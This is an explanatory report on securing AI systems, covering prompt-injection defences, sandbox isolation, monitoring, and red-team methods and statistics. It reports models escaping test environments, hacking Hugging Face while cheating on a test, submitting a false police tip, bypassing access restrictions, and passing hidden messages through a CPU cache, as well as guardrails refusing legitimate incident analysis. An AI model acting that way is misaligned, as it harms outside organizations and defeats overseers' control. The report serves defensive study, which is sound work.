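David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the model can do when they succeed. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open the company's files. Ordinary software outside the model enforces this limit, so clever wording can't change it.

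Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, built a more flexible version called CaMeL in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts facts such as addresses from the untrusted material. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before every action. If an injected address becomes the recipient of a confidential file, the rules can block the email.

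CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with its security guarantees in force. The same agent completed 84% without protection. That loss of 7 percentage points is much smaller than PIGuard's 35, though the models and tests differed. CaMeL's guarantees cover the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads, so hidden text could still make a summary wrong. They also depend on someone writing sensible rules. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a related idea to coding agents by having the software around the model store the permissions and check them each time the agent tries to use a tool.

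Users can reduce the risk by giving precise instructions, because an agent that has to find its next step in a document is more likely to follow instructions an attacker has put there. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user fully specified the request.

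### Eleven months without a filter

Even an accurate filter only protects the traffic it runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them and had not adequately screened many of them. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got one of these jobs.

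The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so reviewers had nothing to notice. A rule to fail closed when the filter crashes would not have helped, because the filter hadn't crashed. Counting flags separately for each platform might have helped. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's later trial, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags, so a count of zero should have raised suspicion. Operators can also regularly send a forbidden test prompt along every route and raise an alarm if the model answers.

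Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-team exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although the search could have missed a well-disguised request. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. It has corrected the risk rating in its February report from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the affected category as known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

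### Refusals that hindered defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face names none. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

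A filter that checks only text can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both may send the same commands. The filters also didn't slow this attack. OpenAI later reported that its own models had carried it out while trying to cheat on a test, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

AI companies have responded with trusted-access programmes, which relax some filters for people whose identity and work the company has checked. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity offers an access level called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must turn on stronger account security, and monitoring continues. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

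In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a vulnerability with the standard filters, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders use these demonstrations to decide what to fix first. For authorized attack exercises, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that Daybreak Blue isn't meant to allow. OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology.

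Checking identity gives the AI company information that isn't in the text of a request, but it also makes a trusted account more valuable to steal. OpenAI includes stolen accounts among the threats it plans for. Approval takes time, so a company that applies only once it is under attack may get access too late. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their commercial models on real malicious material before an attack and to keep a local model ready. A local model also keeps sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face's log referred to stolen credentials, and the company analysed it without sending them outside its own systems.

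## How is code written or run by AI models kept isolated?

Many models now run commands, install software and open web pages, in finished products and during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, models in development may not have completed their safety training. A command can do harm by accident, through a prompt injection, or as an unauthorized action by the model. To test how readily its models take unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible hacking exercises in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The exercises required attack code, which probably made such attempts more likely than in ordinary work. Even so, relying on a model's restraint alone is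 risky, so operators run its code in a sandbox.

### What the code still shares with the system around it

Sandboxes differ mainly in what the code inside shares with everything outside. This matters because a flaw in a shared part may let the code escape. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and devices.

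| Means of isolation | What the code still shares | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on an ordinary process | The kernel, and often many of the machine's files | Almost none | Someone has to list what the program may do |
| Container | The kernel | Very little | Someone has to build and update the image |
| Small virtual machine | The physical machine and the software that manages virtual machines | A short delay at the start, extra memory, somewhat slower disks and networks | GPUs and shared files are harder to connect |
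| Separate machine on its own network | Only the links and services that operators leave in place | Slower data transfers, hardware that sits idle between jobs | More machines to buy, set up and repair |

Process limits suit a developer's own computer. Anthropic added them, along with a network filter, to its coding agent Claude Code in 2025. In the company's own use, this cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stayed within the limits no longer needed approval.

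Google's gVisor makes a container safer by handling most of the code's requests itself, so that few reach the shared kernel. In 2019, Young and colleagues found that simple requests took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since made gVisor faster, but the slowdown still depends on the work. A long calculation hardly slows down because it makes few requests, while compiling a large program slows down more because it opens thousands of files.

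A program called a hypervisor separates a virtual machine's own kernel from the physical server, so code that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker, which Agache and colleagues described in 2020, can start a small virtual machine in about 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. An operator can therefore give every task a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards, along with anything the code left behind.

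OpenAI runs its Linux sandboxes as containers inside small virtual machines, according to APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). The container exposes only the folders that the task needs, and code that escapes it must still get past the hypervisor. Firewalls and access rules surround the physical server in case the hypervisor also fails.

Virtual machines on the same server still share its processor. In OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate virtual machines had no network and no file that both could write to, but they exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. APPSO notes that the agents had hints in most of these tests, so the results don't show that a model would readily find this channel. The channel doesn't lead to the internet, but it matters when operators rely on two agents working independently, such as when one checks the other. Running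 the agents on different physical machines would remove the channel but make it harder to keep every machine busy.

The most thorough option is an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said an air gap would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the added security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI still keeps some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and logins.

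### Outbound traffic and credentials

Code that can't contact anything outside can do much less harm, even with full control of its sandbox. Operators therefore block all outbound traffic by default and allow only a few listed destinations. A list of forbidden addresses would never be complete. Caps on how much data can leave help protect model weights, but for untrusted code the destination matters more, because one short command to somebody else's server can do damage.

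Network restrictions have to be enforced outside the sandbox, because code that controls a machine can switch off that machine's own firewall. OpenAI tested its outer network restrictions in a copy of its training environment by giving agents full control of the server that hosts the sandboxes and checking whether the restrictions still stopped them.

OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages where models can practise using the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Stored pages can't process orders or accept forms, so some tasks need a working imitation of the site. WebArena, a research project, provides imitations of online shops, forums and sites for managing software projects.

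An offline copy of a website also protects people outside the evaluation from a model's mistakes. In an evaluation at Anthropic, a model submitted a police tip form with invented information, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The police system treated the form as spam, but if the model had been using an offline copy, the form would not have reached the police at all.

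Credentials should stay outside the sandbox, because code can steal any key it can read. A separate program, called a proxy, can hold the key instead. When the code sends a request without a key, the proxy checks that the task permits it, adds the key and forwards it. In the web version of Claude Code, for example, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token and checks that the agent is changing only the branch it was assigned. Such a proxy could have kept Opus 5 to one model and one budget in the *RSIGym* experiment, where the agent found a key that gave access to others. But the code can still misuse anything the proxy allows, so a proxy that forwards every request keeps the key secret but leaves the account open to misuse.

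### Why a package store is part of the boundary

Code in a sandbox often needs ready-made packages. An operator can provide them without giving the sandbox direct internet access by running an internal package store, which downloads packages from a public index and passes them on. The store is then connected to both the sandbox and the internet. If a flaw in the store's software lets the sandboxed code control it, that code can use the store's internet access despite the firewall. If several sandboxes can write to the store, code in one can also use it to pass messages or tampered packages to the others.

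The store therefore needs as much protection as the hypervisor. An operator can fill it with approved packages in advance and then remove its internet connection, make it read-only, or give each group of tasks its own copy. But an agent that needs a missing package then has to wait until someone adds it.

Logging and login services can also give agents a route to the internet. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI removed many outside connections but kept those for measurements, logs and authentication. It then had AI agents attack copies of the system. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI had given them source code and hints, so an agent in ordinary training would have found this harder.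 According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI has since patched the software, tightened the network rules and informed the vendors.

An agent can also escape its isolation through a program that only reads its output, such as an automatic grader, because a specially made file may exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for such programs too.

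### The 2026 incidents and what the developers changed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face reached outside systems through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations during tests because a partner's environment was open to the internet. In late July or early August, Meta disclosed a similar case, also caused by a testing company's incorrect setting, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a poorly filtered service for looking up web addresses.

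Stronger virtual machines would not have helped Anthropic's partner, since the models had nothing to break out of. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. It has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

1. Inspect the sandbox's configuration, then have the model itself try to get out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
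2. Confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it.
3. Verify before every evaluation that the only open connection leads to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside.
4. State the limits in the prompt as instructions, such as not to use the internet, and not as claims about the environment.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the exercise if it leaves its permitted scope.

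The fourth practice comes from the incidents. The prompts included a false statement that the models had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

Anthropic now uses a classifier internally that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, but it can stop only the actions it recognizes. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox software, although models had exploited various misconfigurations without compromising anything outside.

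Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that a wider search found further cases, which it rates as significantly less severe. In some, models had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic then restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some of them offline. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a test. This is only weak evidence that the tools would stop new kinds of behaviour, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like.

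OpenAI's main new rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that the failure of one workload or supporting service must not by itself open access to the internet or another internal network. The company also monitors models in stages during training and testing, much as it filters Astra's conversations with customers. Detectors that use little compute run at every token, and more compute-intensive automated investigators follow up anything suspicious.

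OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 360 commands in the combined hour, so these deadlines can limit a long intrusion but can't prevent a quick one.

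In the September incident, monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed and staff were confused. Detection was well within the target, but the response far exceeded a 30-minute limit. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the model's internet access. It also decided not to resume training that model, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports.

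These safeguards require computing power and can delay training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. In August, it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its environments, and after the September incident it stopped frontier training for 11 days. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still presents sandboxes as one safeguard among several, alongside alignment training, blocking and monitoring.

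These descriptions come from the companies, and outsiders have checked little of them. Anthropic claimed that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside could evaluate this claim because Anthropic had not released the logs. He also noted that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has announced an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Outside evaluators of OpenAI's new training environment said they had not verified all the fixes, according to Diario TI.

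### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, such as a container, a virtual machine and a firewall, and each fails to stop one escape attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, one event that disables all three at once. The layers then fail together in 1% of cases for that reason, and in one thousandth of the remaining 99% by coincidence. If *c* is the chance of a common-cause failure, *p* the chance that a single layer fails and *n* the number of layers, then:

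chance that everything fails = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With *c* = 0.01, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, the probability of a complete failure is 0.01099, or about 1.1%, which is about 11 times what it would be without the common cause.

| Number of layers | All fail, no common cause | All fail, 1% common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
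| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Adding a fourth layer reduces the risk tenfold if the layers are fully independent, but only from 1.10% to 1.01% if they share the 1% weakness. Halving that weakness instead would reduce the risk to about 0.6%. Two fully independent layers are about as good as eight that share the weakness, so RAND's requirement of eight layers at SL5 makes sense only together with its condition that each layer must hold even if all the others fail.

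The difference matters most when there are many attempts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Casar's letter. If one run in a hundred included a serious escape attempt (an invented rate), there would be about 1,410 attempts. Three independent layers would let one or two succeed, and three layers with the common weakness would let about 15 succeed.

Separate controls can easily end up with a common cause of failure. The setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors also turned off the logging that might have revealed the gap. LiteLLM had several release controls, but the project owner's token could override them. In a sandbox, the common cause could be an administrator's account that controls both the virtual machines and the firewall, or a configuration file that both read.

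A skilled agent can also cause several layers to fail together. The calculation treats failures as chance events, but an agent that can find an unknown flaw in a hypervisor is also more likely to find one in a firewall. Using layers that take different skills to defeat helps somewhat. Different software, separate administrator accounts and separate teams also help somewhat, though each gives the operator more to maintain.

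## What does a red-team exercise involve, and what can its result prove?

A developer can have a red team attack the system to look for weaknesses that several layers share. If the team finds a weakness, the developer knows it exists, but it is much harder to work out what the developer has learned if the team finds nothing.

### What the team attacks

In an exercise against the infrastructure, the team tries to reach something valuable, such as the weights, through stolen passwords, unpatched software or badly configured networks, and may never send the model a prompt. In an exercise against the model and its guardrails, the team tries to obtain forbidden output or an unauthorized action without attacking the servers. It writes prompts as a customer would, or plants text where the model will read it.

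An exercise against the whole organization can combine these and also target the staff. The team may send employees fake emails, phone the help desk or try to walk into the building. Usually only a few managers know about it beforehand, because it also tests whether anyone notices the intrusion and how quickly they respond. Such an exercise might have revealed the failed automatic stop and the confusion among staff that prolonged OpenAI's September incident.

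A company can pass one kind of red-team exercise and fail another. Intruders got into Fireworks AI through rented machines that expert jailbreakers testing its models would not have noticed. Some attacks also use both the model and the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft exercise in which the team used prompt injections to make a model write a program, then ran the program to extract private user data. A team that tested only the model, or only the software, could have missed this attack.

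### From threat model to retest

A typical exercise has seven steps:

1. **Threat model.** The team and the system's owner decide whom the team will imitate and which harm matters most. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it.
2. **Scope and rules.** They agree which systems the team may attack, which methods it may not use, what it should do with any real data it finds, and whom to call if something breaks.
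3. **Access.** The owner gives the team anything from an ordinary customer account to source code and employee credentials.
4. **Attack.** The team looks for weaknesses and records each step so that others can reproduce it.
5. **Severity rating.** The team estimates how much harm each weakness could do and how easily an attacker could use it.
6. **Repair.** The owner fixes the weaknesses, starting with the worst.
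7. **Retest.** The team repeats the successful attacks, along with variations, to check that the repairs work.

In one case, Microsoft's red team imitated a hostile user of a service that processed videos with generative AI. It scanned the service's components and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made file could cause this version to send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not reach. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which limits the damage if someone finds another flaw in it.

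If a red team finds nothing, that is better evidence of security when the team had the source code and live filter scores than when it had only a customer account, since a patient attacker may learn the design or steal it. Limited access is more useful for testing whether staff would notice a real intruder.

Jailbreak severity is hard to compare between companies because jailbreaks, unlike ordinary software flaws, have no widely used scoring scale. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with industry partners. Until one exists, each company sets its own standard, as OpenAI did when outside firms tested Astra.

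Retesting should cover old findings as well as new ones, because a later change can undo a fix. For Astra, OpenAI checked that its safeguards still covered the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods. Each successful attack is also worth trying on the developer's other models. NIST reported after a public red-teaming competition that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

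### Who should do the attacking?

| Attackers | Main cost | What they are good at finding | What they tend to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Salaries | Flaws in unfinished systems, flaws that require inside knowledge | Mistakes that follow from assumptions they share with the designers |
| Outside experts | A fee for each exercise | Subtle flaws, chains of several weaknesses | Anything that takes longer to find than the contract lasts |
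| Bug bounty participants | Prizes, and staff time to sort the reports | Many different flaws, including common ones | Parts of the system that nobody chooses to attack |
| Government institutes | Public money, and the developer's time and secrets | Flaws that require knowledge of national security threats | Systems that developers don't offer for testing |
| Automated attackers | Computing power | Flaws that show up after many attempts and variations | New kinds of attack, harms that require human judgement |

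A bug bounty is a public offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Participants in one spent 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype filter. Professional testers on a typical US salary of about $125,000 a year would have cost around $180,000 for the same hours, though an hour of a volunteer's work may be worth less. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

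Automated attackers are now cheap enough to compete with professionals at attacking infrastructure. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent system called ARTEMIS on a real network. Two versions, which cost $18 and $59 an hour to run, found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. A professional's salary comes to about $60 an hour. ARTEMIS finished second overall, ahead of 90% of the human participants, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. But it tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best human participants used the flaws they found to get further into the network. On one device, ARTEMIS reported some weak settings but missed a much worse flaw that would have let it run its own commands.

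One automated run is not enough, because an attacker that can break in may fail on any given try. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs against a system with known flaws. One model fully broke in during 85% of its runs and another during 56%. A company that ran the weaker model once would have a 44% chance of seeing no full break-in. With five independent runs, that chance would fall to about 1.6%. The paper recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target, which would cost under $20 at its estimate of roughly $0.30 to $0.60 a run. The weaker model could also reveal more of the ways in, because it took 98 different paths in 100 runs.

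OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison of people and machines at attacking models. The researchers trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections by competing with defending models that were learning at the same time. They then gave it scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red could test attacks on the target before submitting one. The ordinary model GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not test its attacks first.

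*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, its automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human red-teamers 100%. But the two studies used different automated attackers and measured success differently. The 100% is the combined result of a competition with over 500 participants, so one person's success was enough. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate, which puts people at a disadvantage if most of them fail and a few are brilliant. They also note that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

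Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, so most companies have to use existing models, which may refuse to carry out red-teaming. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the model in charge of one automated system sometimes mistook an authorized test for a harmful request. Hugging Face's staff had the same problem with guardrails when they analysed their attack logs.

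### What Microsoft had learned by 2025

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work. One is to choose attacks based on what a system can do and where people use it. Encoded requests are of little use against a small model that can't decode them, and a model that summarizes patient records needs more careful testing than the same model helping a novelist.

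The team also learned that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimized ones. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the team put the instructions in a picture. The team found old-fashioned software flaws too, such as the outdated video program, in otherwise new products.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Developers can use a benchmark to compare many models, but it covers only harms people have already thought of, while a red team can explore new ones. Microsoft's team, for example, connected a persuasive model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam by itself.

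The team built a tool called PyRIT to generate and score large numbers of attacks. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, repeating an attack also helps estimate how often a failure occurs. People were still often needed to judge the results, including medical and weapons experts and speakers of other languages. The team also tested for harms that involve no attacker, such as a bad reply to someone in distress. These are harder to measure than a break-in because people may disagree about what counts as harm.

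The last lesson is that the work never ends, and that a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that most models were cheap to jailbreak. Newer filters have since made the best-protected models much harder to jailbreak, but automated attackers have also improved.

### The US and UK institutes and Anthropic's safeguards

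Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers under voluntary agreements. Anthropic let them try early versions before release, along with models that had no, partial or full protection. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added safeguard. They could also see from an unprotected model how harmful a complete answer would be, and so judge how much a successful jailbreak had obtained.

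The institutes also received descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on forbidden content and live classifier scores. With the scores, testers could see whether a change to a prompt had brought them closer to success, even if the filter still blocked the prompt. The testers were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers during critical phases.

| What the institutes found | What Anthropic did |
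| --- | --- |
| Certain false notes in the text, such as a claim that a person had reviewed it, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognize them | Redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved the detection of disguised text |
| Harmful text passed when split into harmless-looking pieces | Improved the filters for the gaps this revealed |
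| An automated system refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The redesign is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it dealt with a whole class of attacks rather than a single prompt. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no figures for how long the attacks took or how many similar ones worked after the changes. The institutes had far more information than an ordinary attacker would, so their successes don't show how easily such an attacker could have done the same. Their access was an advantage for finding flaws before release, and Anthropic says it led to the discovery of more complex ones.

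### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose a team attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a success rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system with a success rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this by saying, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. For *n* failures and no successes, the limit is:

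upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Zero successes in 300 attempts is thus compatible with as many as 10,000 successes in a million. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a success, which is practical only for an automated attacker. The 95% means that a system with a success rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

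The calculation assumes that later attempts resemble those in the test. A team that tried 300 versions of the same idea may have learned little about others. Real attackers also choose their targets, and after a single success, they and others can reuse the method.

Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder than others. If so, the average success rate is too high for the hard scenarios and too low for the easy ones.

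Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, show that a short test can be misleading. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each round of ten attacks. Five of their defences relied on extra instructions to the model or on screening the prompts. None of the five had leaked all three secrets after 250 attacks, but all of them did within 3,000. The attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, after roughly 390 attacks on the weakest defence and 2,770 on the strongest.

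Another defence blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including those in which the researchers combined it with the other defences. By the formula, this puts the success rate below 0.02%. But the researchers detected leaks by searching for the same kind of exact match that the filter blocked. If the model had leaked a secret in altered form, for example with changed spelling, the filter and the scoring program could both have missed it. The result is therefore good evidence only that the filter stops exact copies. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

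### When attackers adapt to a defence

Researchers often test a new defence against a list of attacks that worked on older systems. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

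Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request so that the model won't lose track of it. Against these, the success rate was as low as 1% for fixed attacks but more than 95% for adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, adapting the attacks raised the rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the filter that made an agent much less useful in *AutoDojo*, did better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

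Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so the defences did fail. The percentages are less informative about ordinary crime, because the researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power and, for some attacks, detailed feedback from the defence. They also tested each defence on its own and used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

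Newer defences have done better, though few have faced an equally demanding test. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which, like CaMeL, enforces rules outside the model each time an agent uses a tool. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results fit the argument for putting the limits in ordinary software. But the researchers used only one small, weak model and one targeted attack, written by hand, and they say a stronger, automatically optimized attack has yet to be tried.

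*MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages before a model reads a document. Its developers attacked it themselves, with full knowledge of how it works, and succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. Publishing the higher rate makes the test more credible, but an outsider with no stake in the defence might find a better attack.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's models with teams of AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. When Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash ran the attack, the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

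| Defence | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adapted or stronger attacks | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon's own resistance | 0% within 150 attempts | 13% within 150 attempts, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

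The two weaker attackers failed 30,000 times in total. Applying the formula to those failures would have given an upper limit of 0.01% on the success rate per attempt. The stronger attacker then broke 34 scenarios in at most 32,000 attempts, a rate more than ten times that limit. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the limit would have applied only to the weaker attackers. A developer can't avoid this error by running more tests with them.

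Google had switched off the defences outside the model, and the unwanted actions were harmless in themselves. A complete product might have resisted more often, and a model may be more likely to refuse a request to steal data than one to record somebody's blood pressure. The results therefore show how the model behaves without those defences, not how often such attacks succeed in practice.

### What an exercise can miss

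Red-team exercises have a time limit that real attackers don't have. Most exercises also leave out some systems, perhaps because a supplier owns them or because interrupting them would be costly. Sometimes nobody thinks to test the relevant situation. For example, Anthropic's extensive tests of its bioweapon classifiers could not reveal that the classifiers were switched off for contractors.

Anthropic also tests its models for dangerous behaviour before release. It has now examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's first search missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic says it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits. It had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and could not be solved within the permitted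 systems.

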